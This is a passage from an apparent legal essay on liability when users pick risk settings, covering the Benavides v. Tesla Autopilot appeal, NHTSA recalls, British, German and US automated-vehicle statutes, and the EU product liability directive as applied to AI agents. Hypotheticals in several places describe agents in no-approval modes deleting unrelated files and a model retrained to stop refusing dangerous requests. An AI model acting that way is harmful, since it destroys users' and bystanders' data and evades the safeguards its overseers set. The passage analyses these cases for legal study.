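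Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Three questions in the appeal matter for other products with risk settings.

The first issue is whether the driver's recklessness should have ended the case. Tesla says that no car can be foolproof, and that Florida does not make manufacturers insure the public against every misuse. The plaintiffs answer that McGee misused Autopilot in a way Tesla could foresee and had recorded.

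The second is whether liability discourages safety features. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), several business groups argue that Tesla might have avoided the suit by selling the car without driver assistance, and they call the verdict an "innovation tax". This is a serious objection if Autopilot makes most drivers safer. But the plaintiffs claimed that this version made drivers less attentive, and a rule that excused every feature with some safety benefit would give manufacturers little reason to fix such a problem.

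The third is the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla wants the court to apply the cap to the $43 million it owes, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap applied to the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the award could stand. On Tesla's reading, assigning part of the fault to the user reduces both the compensation the maker owes and the most a jury can add as punishment.

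Tesla also argues against any punitive damages. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had followed industry practice and repeatedly warned against misuse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) summarises a brief supporting Tesla's position, and Florida's attorney general has filed another. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

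Tesla has since settled other suits, including one over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Settlements set no precedent, so the Eleventh Circuit's decision will be unusually influential.

### Two trials that Tesla won

In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a curb on a city street with Autopilot on. The airbag broke her jaw. Like McGee, Hsu had used Autopilot on a kind of road where the manual warned against using it. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself, and they blamed the crash on distraction.

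The main difference between the cases is who sued. Hsu had turned Autopilot on, received the warnings and was supposed to be watching the road, so Tesla could use all three facts against her. None of this was true of Benavides Leon or Angulo. In their case, the same facts about McGee only supported assigning him a larger share of the blame.

A claim can also fail when the injured person was not driving. In October 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, found for Tesla after a Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph, hit a tree and caught fire. The driver, Micah Lee, died, and his two passengers were seriously hurt. The passengers and Lee's estate said that Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. The jurors found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three.

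The *Benavides* plaintiffs had less to prove about Autopilot itself. Nobody disputed that it was engaged to some degree, and the plaintiffs did not need to show that it had malfunctioned, because they objected to how Tesla had designed it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, published before the verdict, suggested that jurors might be more willing to blame designers for users' mistakes when a company markets its product as the start of an autonomous future. Three juries are too few to test that idea.

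### The rolling-stop recall

McGee could turn Autopilot on or off and set its speed. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, is still driver assistance despite its name, but it also lets drivers choose a profile that determines how assertively the car drives.

By early 2022, the test version offered three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla told drivers that a car in the Average or Assertive profile might perform "rolling stops", passing a stop sign without fully stopping. It did so at up to 5.6 mph, and only at intersections where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also needed a clear view and had to detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

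In late January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars. It used a software update to disable the feature that let them roll through stop signs. NHTSA's reason was that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and Musk said there had been no safety issue because the cars slowed down and continued only when the way was clear.

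Federal law requires recalls for safety defects in vehicles. The regulator treated the rolling stop as a defect in the car, even though drivers had selected it, and did not accept their choice as a reason to leave the feature in place. However, a recall is not a court judgment. No judge heard evidence, nobody had to prove that the feature had injured anyone, and a company may agree to a recall to avoid a fight with its regulator.

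The recall is weaker evidence about profiles that stay within the law. American traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, so drivers could never use the recalled feature legally. A profile that follows other cars more closely or changes lanes more often may be legal in one situation and dangerous in another, so a claim over it would probably depend on the risk-utility test.

### What the regulator has done since

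NHTSA went further in February 2023, when Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving. One of the faults was that the system might not adequately account for a driver's decision to set a speed above the limit, so managing the driver's choice was part of what the software was supposed to do. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but issued the recall.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The regulator closed its investigation in April 2024 and, as quoted by Tesla, described a mismatch between a "weak driver engagement system" and Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and drivers could easily reverse it. A developer that lets users turn off a new safeguard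 could face the same criticism.

In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next most assertive one, Hurry. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. This is consistent with the recalls, because the driver has a duty to obey the law and the maker has a separate duty to sell a safe car, and NHTSA enforces only the maker's duty.

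The same month, the agency opened a separate investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. In 2026 it upgraded another inquiry, into how the system performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, which Electrek describes as one step from a forced recall. The first inquiry bears on whether a driver who selects an assertive profile can trust the software to obey traffic signals, although neither inquiry is about a particular profile.

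By contrast, if Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones, as a complaint alleges, Tesla cannot blame a driver's choice, because no customer is driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that the agency began evaluating the complaint on October 9, 2026, based on three videos, with no crashes reported.

### The driver who chose and supervised

Tesla's best reply in all these cases is that an informed adult chose the feature and agreed to supervise it. The evidence for this was strong in *Benavides*. McGee had to switch on Autosteer while parked and accept its limits, and each time he used it, he got a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel. He knew Autosteer would not stop for stop signs. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

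The reply is strongest when the driver takes full control. In July 2026, the NTSB reported on a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the software. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating. A driver who floors the accelerator has done more than choose a setting. McGee never pressed his more than a fifth of the way, and the car kept steering, so he could more plausibly believe it was still helping him.

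When a driver chooses an assertive profile, liability depends much on how quickly the danger develops. Suppose a driver selects Mad Max and the car cruises at 20 mph over the limit for ten minutes before hitting someone. The driver had plenty of time to notice the speed and reduce it, so jurors would probably put much of the blame on the driver. Now suppose the car suddenly swerves into a gap and hits a motorcyclist while the driver is watching the road with both hands on the wheel. Tesla could still argue that the driver chose a profile with more lane changes, but not that better supervision would have prevented the crash.

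Coding agents are usually more like the swerving car, because the user may not have time to intervene. Tassos M. could have watched every command on his screen and still been too late to save his drive.

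## Automated-driving laws and the user's remaining duties

A person using Tesla's Autopilot must watch the road, so jurors can blame that person for looking away. They can't do so as easily when the car has an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task and needs no human supervision while engaged. Britain, Germany and several American states have passed laws for such cars that address who counts as the driver, who pays the victim first, who can recover that money from someone else, and which acts make the user liable again.

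Suppose a commuter's car has a menu for how closely it follows other vehicles. The commuter picks the shortest distance, turns on the automated system and watches a film on the car's built-in screen. The car brakes too late and hits a cyclist, who suffers £50,000 in losses.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the British government may authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the system may drive. It also requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to make sure that the car continues to meet the standard. The company must be reputable, competent and financially sound.

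When the system is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from how the car drives. According to the Scottish Law Commission, which helped design the scheme, this immunity covers dangerous driving, speeding and running a red light. The government can instead fine the company or order it to compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance".

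The user-in-charge still has most of a driver's other duties. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that they must hold a licence, be sober, stay awake and remain in the driving seat. The commuter may watch a film on the built-in screen, but not on a phone. The Act also makes it an offence to use the system if a careful user would have seen at the start that the car's condition made this dangerous.

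The immunity does not apply in four situations:

1. The car has properly asked the user to take over, and the time allowed has run out.
2. The user has left the car parked or stopped illegally.
3. The car has used a road without someone paying the toll or charge.
4. The system is running outside its authorised places or circumstances because the user, or someone else with the user's knowledge, deliberately interfered with the car's equipment.

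The Act does not set how long a user has to take over. The Department for Transport cites a United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping systems that allows at least ten seconds. The car must keep driving safely during that time and cope safely if the user never responds. If it fails to cope as required, the user keeps the immunity for the resulting offence. The immunity can also cover an offence just after the car hands back control, if the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would. That protection would matter in a crash like the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where Autopilot switched off less than two seconds before impact.

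A user who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. The Act also protects someone who could not reasonably have known that the government had changed or withdrawn the car's authorisation. A software user whose settings changed overnight could make a similar argument for leniency.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The provisions on authorisation and the user-in-charge were not in force on June 12, 2026. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of the statement in a June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and accepted comments until September 9, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Two smaller provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, extending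 the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software.

### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

The 2024 Act protects users from prosecution, while an earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay people for their injuries and for most damage to their property. The cyclist has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer must also compensate the commuter for any injuries, whereas compulsory insurance for an ordinary car covers only the driver's liability to others.

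The cyclist's own carelessness would reduce the insurer's payment, but the commuter's would not. If a court found the cyclist 20% to blame, the insurer would pay £40,000.

After the insurer and the cyclist have settled the amount, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist. According to the Department for Transport, that could be another driver or the vehicle's producer. The insurer must prove what the cyclist would have had to prove, such as a defect in the car. The Act therefore doesn't make product claims easier to win, but it moves their cost and delay from an injured person to a company that can afford experts.

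The user's conduct affects this scheme in three ways. First, the insurer owes the person in charge nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was inappropriate to do so. Someone who turned the system on in thick fog, knowing it could not drive safely in it, might lose their claim. The cyclist would still receive compensation.

The second exception concerns software changes that the insurance policy prohibits. If the commuter had installed unofficial software that directly caused the crash, the policy could exclude the commuter's own claim. The insurer would still have to pay the cyclist £50,000, but could recover it from the commuter as far as the policy allowed. For an insured person who did not take out the policy, such as the commuter's partner, these consequences apply only if they knew that the policy prohibited the change.

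Third, the same consequences follow when an insured person fails to install an update that they know, or ought to know, is safety-critical. The Act defines an update as safety-critical if the car would be unsafe to use without it, so this rule does not apply to an owner who postpones a new map display.

These provisions place the loss on a careless user without requiring the victim to collect from that user. In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 loss caused by an AI agent, the bystander in a several-liability state could not recover $600,000 because the user had no money. Under the British scheme, the insurer bears the risk that the user cannot pay, at least for injuries. A statutory limit applies to property damage.

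In a chapter on the Act, Goudkamp calls it by far the most significant British legal development on civil liability for automated vehicles. The Act has been in force since April 21, 2021, but in the form published in 2024 it covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. In June 2026, the government said that Great Britain had no self-driving vehicles deployed at scale, so courts have had little opportunity to interpret the Act.

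### Germany's keeper and driver

When Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow highly and fully automated driving, it kept the human as the driver. Under the statute, as reproduced by Haufe, anyone who activates such a system and uses it to control the car is a driver, even when not steering, so the commuter watching the film would still be driving.

The car's keeper, usually its owner or lessee, is the first person liable to the cyclist. Ashurst explains that the keeper is liable regardless of fault, while the driver is liable only if at fault. According to Gen Re's *Revision of the Road Traffic Act almost paves the way*, the law presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this. The cyclist can also claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer, so in practice an insurer usually pays first in Germany too.

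The upper house of parliament proposed extending strict liability under the Road Traffic Act to makers of automated vehicles, but the proposal failed, according to Gen Re. An insurer seeking to recover its payout from the carmaker therefore needs another legal ground, such as a product defect. Parliament did double the limits on what victims can recover under the keeper's strict liability for accidents caused by automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

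A German driver using an automated driving system can look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over. Drivers must take over immediately when the system signals them to. According to Gleiss Lutz, the same duty applies when drivers notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for proper use no longer exist. A Bundestag document interprets "immediately" as without culpable delay.

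The German duty is heavier than the British one. If heavy snow covered the lane markings and the car did not react, a British user-in-charge could generally wait for a request to take over without risking prosecution for the car's driving. A German driver who failed to notice the snow because they were watching a film could be at fault even though the car had issued no such request.

The car must record where and when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system asks the driver to take over or has a technical fault. The law requires this record to be deleted after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. A driver can use the record to rebut the presumption of fault, for instance by showing that the system was on and gave no warning.

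In 2021, Germany added rules for cars that need no driver. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes central approval of the vehicles, with state and local authorities involved in approving where they operate. A technical supervisor oversees the car and, according to the Library of Congress (2021), must be a natural person who can switch it off and activate driving manoeuvres for it. The keeper has this role but may delegate it. Passengers have few duties beyond basic ones such as wearing a seat belt.

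The statute requires the car to check any manoeuvre the technical supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must reject it and bring itself to a safe state. Few AI agents are subject to a comparable requirement to reject dangerous instructions from the person in charge of them.

### American states

American states regulate drivers, while the federal government regulates vehicle design. State laws on automated driving therefore deal more with who broke traffic law than with who must compensate the victim.

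Texas passed a law in 2017 that treats the owner of the automated driving system as the car's operator while the system is engaged, even if that person is not in the car, but "solely" for assessing compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. The owner is easy to identify when one company owns both a fleet of robotaxis and their software. It is less clear who owns the system in a private car if the maker licenses the software to the buyer and keeps updating it. The car must also have ordinary liability insurance. In Britain the insurer would have to pay regardless of fault, but in Texas an injured cyclist would normally need to prove that someone was negligent or that the car was defective.

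Arizona instead treats the system as the driver under its traffic laws. Because software can't pay a fine, police can cite the person who certified to the state that the driverless car would obey the law.

Michigan also treats the system as the driver for this purpose, but it gives carmakers more protection. If another person converts a maker's car into an automated one or modifies its automated equipment, the maker is not liable for the resulting damage unless the defect that caused it was already present when the maker built the car. The statute makes no exception for changes the maker could have foreseen. Its effect resembles the rule in *Robinson*, where the buyer cut a hole in a machine's safety gate, and avoids the long disputes about foreseeable modification that followed in other states. But a carmaker that runs certain automated fleets in Michigan must assume liability for incidents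 in which its system is at fault.

California defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. Under that definition, police had no obvious person to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates its permit. The notice does not determine whether the manufacturer is liable to an injured person.

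The commuter's accident would lead to different results in three of these places:

| Question | Britain, once the 2024 Act is in force | Germany, car with a driver | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the driver? | The commuter, but with immunity for the way the car drives | The commuter | The owner of the driving system, for traffic law only |
| Who pays the cyclist first? | The car's insurer | Usually the keeper's insurer | Whoever the cyclist proves liable, or that person's insurer |
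| Who can recover the money? | The insurer, from anyone else liable to the cyclist | The insurer, from the carmaker if it is liable | A defendant that paid more than its share, from the others at fault |
| What can make the user bear the loss? | A prohibited software change or a missed safety update | Failing to take over when asked or when the need is obvious | Ordinary negligence |

### Preferences the user may set

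The provisions described above deal with whether the system was on, whether it was in the right place and whether somebody altered it. None mentions a user's preferences about speed, following distance or assertiveness, and they leave open what happens when the user picks a riskier option that the maker has lawfully provided.

Other rules limit which driving profiles manufacturers can offer. The first of Britain's draft safety principles requires self-driving vehicles to obey traffic law, including speed limits. In an earlier consultation, the Law Commissions had asked whether automated vehicles should ever exceed those limits. German law also requires automated systems to be able to follow traffic rules. A profile like Tesla's Mad Max would therefore be hard to approve in either country if it drove above the speed limit, though a profile that stayed below the limit would not raise this problem.

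Following distance is less clear-cut, because traffic laws often require only a safe gap. The UN lane-keeping rule originally set a minimum of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 metres. A maker could let the user choose a longer gap. Britain's draft principles require the car to adapt to the road and weather and "maintain safe margins", without giving a number. A fixed gap that is safe on a dry road might not meet that standard on ice.

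If the authorised menu included the commuter's short gap, the commuter would probably keep the British immunity. The exception applies only to someone who deliberately interferes with equipment and so makes the system run outside its authorised conditions. Choosing from the maker's menu does neither. If the car's driving amounted to a traffic offence, the authorised company would answer to the government for it.

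The insurer would also have difficulty using the choice against the commuter. The 2018 Act lets a policy limit the insurer's liability only for prohibited software changes and missed safety updates. A court would probably not treat selecting a following distance as a software change. If so, a clause refusing to cover accidents at the shortest distance would have no effect. The insurer could still charge more for cars that offer that distance.

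The Act leaves other people's liability intact, so the commuter could still face a claim for negligence. The commuter would have a good answer if the government had authorised the car with that menu, since an ordinary user may assume that every setting on it is safe. The answer would be weaker if the screen had warned against the shortest gap on wet roads and it was raining at the time.

The commuter's choice of the shortest gap could matter more in Germany, where the law presumes that the driver was at fault. To escape personal liability, the commuter might have to explain why it was reasonable. In Texas, jurors would consider the choice under ordinary negligence law, alongside any claim that the maker should not have offered such a short gap. Michigan's protection for carmakers would probably not apply, because choosing a setting from the menu does not modify the equipment.

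The records may not show what the user chose. The Department for Transport expects British cars to record events such as when the car starts and stops driving itself, when a human brakes, accelerates or steers, and when the car detects a collision. The German record covers changes of control, requests to take over and faults. Neither list includes the selected following distance. Without it, an insurer could not easily tell whether the car was too close because of the user's choice or because its software miscalculated the gap.

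### The ethical knob

A short following distance saves the passenger a little time and exposes other people to more risk. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor considered an extreme version of this kind of choice in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). They imagined a control that sets whose safety an automated car favours when it cannot avoid a serious accident. The "altruist" setting at one end favours people outside the car, the "egoist" setting at the other end favours its passengers, and the "impartial" setting in the middle gives everyone equal weight.

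Suppose the car can either hit two pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger. If the chance of death is the same in each case, the impartial setting would steer the car into the wall because one death is better than two, while the egoist setting could steer it into the pedestrians. With a setting between these two, the passenger would decide how much more their own life counted than someone else's.

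The legal argument for the knob relies on necessity, a defence that in some legal systems can excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a grave danger. A driver who swerves to save their own life may be able to use it. The defence fits a programmer badly, because a programmer who decides months earlier that a car should sacrifice a pedestrian faces no danger and has plenty of time to think. Contissa and his colleagues argue that the knob returns the decision to the person whose life is at risk, which brings that person's legal position closer to a driver's. The manufacturer would be responsible for offering the choice and carrying it out correctly.

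This argument is more persuasive about punishment than about compensation. Even if necessity excused the passenger, the pedestrians did not choose the setting, and their families would still have losses. Under Britain's 2018 Act, the insurer would have to pay them however the knob was set. The passenger's choice also looks more deliberate than a driver's, because someone who selects "egoist" at home has more time to reflect than a driver with half a second to swerve. An American court could still consider whether offering the egoist setting was a design defect.

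Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue against personal ethics settings in general in *Autonomous Cars* (2017), because they create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose egoist settings save one passenger for every two people they kill outside the car. Each owner has a reason to choose egoism, because it protects them in their own car. But owners also walk, cycle and share the road with other people's cars, so everyone is in more danger if all owners choose egoism. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting that minimises total harm.

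The objection is strong where people's interests are as similar as the example assumes. It is weaker if many passengers would choose an altruistic setting, or if a mandatory setting would make people refuse to buy automated cars that are much safer than human drivers. Even then, letting passengers choose the setting gives pedestrians no say in the risk.

Existing rules already leave little room for the knob. Germany's 2021 law requires driverless cars to give human life the highest priority and, when some danger to life is unavoidable, forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics. According to the Library of Congress, the technical requirements reflect a German ethics commission's findings. Being a passenger may or may not count as a personal characteristic, but a knob that favoured the young over the old would clearly be illegal. Britain's draft principles would have cars minimise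 risk to both occupants and other road users, without increasing it disproportionately for any group. An egoist setting would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

### Applying driving law to software agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the think tank Interface, proposes using British driving law as a model for AI agents. It follows the sensible principle that liability should follow control, and divides agents into five levels of autonomy. At Levels 1 and 2, the user supervises narrow tasks and remains largely liable. Responsibility starts moving to developers at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, developers bear most of it.

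Risk settings make this principle harder to apply because one agent can operate at several levels of autonomy, as Claude Code does in its Manual and bypass modes. If liability followed the level of autonomy, a user could shift it to Anthropic by turning off permission prompts. Matthew Oliver's objection to agency law applies here too, as does the reply that giving up control can itself be negligent.

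British driving law avoids the problem in another way, by letting the commuter stop watching the road only where the government has tested and authorised the car to drive itself. A company with enough money is also responsible for the car. By contrast, a developer can release a mode that lets an agent act without asking, and nobody has to authorise it first. A user of that mode relies on the developer's assurance that it is suitable, though it often comes with a warning that it isn't.

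The 2018 Act also protects users less than Interface suggests. Interface describes it as protecting them from civil liability claims, but the Act expressly leaves other people's liability unchanged. Its main benefit is that victims can collect from an insurer before anyone decides who was at fault.

That part of the scheme could work for agents. If insurance were compulsory for the hosting company's agents and the florist could claim against the insurer, the insurer would pay the $8,000 first. It could then pursue the developer for a defect or the web designer for carelessness. Interface proposes specialised insurance of this kind, along with mandatory logs of agents' decisions. However, the 2018 Act covers only death, injury and property damage, so a copy of it for agents would not help the florist unless legislators extended it to lost income. They would also have to decide how far to extend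 it, because an agent that disables a payment service could cost thousands of shops a day's sales, whereas a car usually damages things within a few metres.

No general law requires an agent's user to have insurance, either. Every car has a registered keeper and a number plate, so a government can check whether it is insured. Many copies of an agent can run at once, sometimes on several companies' servers, and a person harmed by one may not know that an agent was involved. Businesses would be easier to bring into a compulsory insurance scheme than individuals who run agents on their own computers.

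Another difficulty is that agents have no defined area of use. A regulator can authorise a car for certain motorways and test it on those roads, but an agent that starts by editing a web page may end up sending traffic to a stranger's server, as the web designer's did. Anthropic's advice to users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments is the nearest equivalent to an authorised area, but no regulator has approved it. Courts also have no shared set of rules like the Highway Code against which to compare an agent's conduct, and users can change an agent's settings without passing a test like the one drivers take on those rules.

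The distinction between choosing and altering carries over more easily. Britain penalises prohibited software changes, and Michigan protects makers from liability for other people's modifications, but neither rule naturally covers choosing a setting from a menu. Applied to agents, the distinction would draw much the same line as the guard-removal cases. A rule on missed updates could carry over too, although many agents update themselves, which would leave their users fewer updates to miss.

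The rules on taking over could also improve approval prompts. A car's request for the driver to take over must be noticeable, leave enough time to respond and allow for a driver who does nothing. Software agents can often wait hours for a response, while a car on a motorway cannot. But a prompt that shows a command without its consequences gives the user no real chance to take control, so a developer could not fairly rely on it to shift responsibility to the user.

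Germany's duty to react to obvious problems fits cases in which the agent acts without prompting the user. A user who sees an agent deleting the wrong files and leaves it running resembles a driver who ignores snow on the road. A user who was asleep while the agent worked overnight in a no-prompt mode is harder to blame on that ground, because the mode is meant for unattended work. The developer would have to argue that the user was careless to choose that mode for the job.

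## New product liability laws and AI bills

Besides driving laws, lawmakers have been writing liability rules for software and AI in general. These rules rarely mention risk settings, but their definitions of use, misuse and modification determine who is liable when a user picks a setting that the developer offered and somebody is harmed. The European Union has adopted a broad new law, while most of the activity in the United States consists of bills.

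### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products marketed or first used commercially after December 8, 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that one of its recitals treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business. A European court is therefore unlikely to accept the argument OpenAI is making in Florida that a chatbot cannot be a product.

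A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". This test suits bystanders better than the American consumer expectations test because it doesn't depend on what the product's user expected. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including labels and instructions, the needs of the intended users and reasonably foreseeable use. Choosing a setting from the developer's own menu is plainly foreseeable. The directive's recitals also treat a machine user's lapses of concentration as foreseeable, and approving a destructive command after dozens of harmless ones fits that description.

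The directive has no equivalent of the *Scarangella* rule, under which a well-informed buyer's choice can defeat even a bystander's claim. A court could consider the user's expertise when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect, but only as one circumstance among many. Developers get some protection when they improve their products, because a later version with better safeguards does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

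A user who picks a setting the manufacturer offers does not take over the manufacturer's liability. Under the directive, that happens only when someone substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into commercial use. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters or increases the danger. A developer that built a mode in which the system acts without asking will find it hard to argue that it did not foresee people using it. Modifications the manufacturer authorises also count as within its control, so the developer would probably remain liable even if a court treated the change of setting as a modification.

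A company that retrained a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then sold it would probably become a manufacturer itself, but a hobbyist who retrained the model the same way at home would not.

The hosting company from the florist's case could count as a manufacturer even if it modified nothing, because the directive treats a business that sells a product under its own name as a manufacturer. The developer would then be liable as the maker of a defective component, and an injured person could claim the whole loss from either company. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the hosting company's design or instructions had caused the defect. It might be able to prove this if the hosting company had ordered a version with no approval prompts.

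Developers also remain responsible for what they do to an agent after the sale. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. During that time, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was its software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If a developer loosened its agent's default and the new default was unsafe, the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the user had installed the agent before the change.

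### How the directive divides a loss

Suppose a student lets an agent tidy a home server in a mode that never asks for approval. The agent deletes a flatmate's family videos, and recovering them costs €5,000. A court finds the agent defective because it deleted folders unrelated to the task, and finds the student careless for using that mode on a shared machine.

The developer owes the flatmate the full €5,000. Under the directive, courts cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. The developer can try to recover part of the money from the student under national law. If the agent had destroyed the student's own videos, the court could have reduced or refused the award, because the student would have been the injured person as well as the person at fault. The same applies when the fault lies with someone for whom the injured person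 is responsible. A parent might recover less if their child had changed the setting, depending on national law.

This is close to joint and several liability in the United States, but a developer cannot avoid it by being sued in a state with more favorable law. In the earlier example of a $1,000,000 loss, the user was 70% at fault but could pay only $100,000, so a bystander in a several-liability state collected $300,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the user. Under the directive, the developer would owe the full $1,000,000 if the directive covers that kind of loss.

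No contract can limit an injured person's claim under the directive. The liability cap in Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, would have no effect. Companies can still agree among themselves which of them ultimately bears the cost.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of a particular mode. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The developer can ask for the claimant's evidence too, so a user who sues may have to hand over a record of their settings. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the developer may try to rebut this.

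The directive's biggest weakness for this subject is that it excludes many business losses. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work or data they use professionally, and companies cannot claim on their own behalf. The directive therefore does not cover the florist's $8,000 in lost orders or PocketOS's database, and it would not have covered the florist's order records if the agent had wiped them. A photographer who lost a drive to an agent, as Tassos M. did, could claim for holiday pictures but not for pictures of a client's wedding. Anyone with an excluded loss has to rely on national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place and which may well put the loss on the user.

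### What national parliaments have done

Member states had until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and many started late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps. The law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

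The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so an injured person normally cannot use it directly against a private company in a country that has not passed a law to implement it. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ in ways that affect agents. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with available scientific knowledge. This is an obvious defense for the developer of a model that behaves unexpectedly, but Finland will not allow it. Denmark plans to keep its rule that a distributor must prove it did not make a defective product dangerous. A Danish hosting company that resold an agent and loosened its default settings would have trouble proving that.

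### When a deployer becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but does not provide compensation for harm. Its strictest duties fall on the "provider" of a high-risk system, roughly what American bills call the developer. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Switching to a mode that the provider planned for does none of these. The Act treats a change as a substantial modification only if the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it. A company that set a general-purpose agent to reject job applicants would become a provider because it changed the agent's purpose. Using the same agent in the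 same mode to edit web pages would not change the company's status.

The Act can still affect who pays. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system, so a deployer that ignored a warning against unsupervised use could face a stronger negligence claim. In a claim against the provider, a court applying the product liability directive will presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

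The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI systems, including negligence by their users. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

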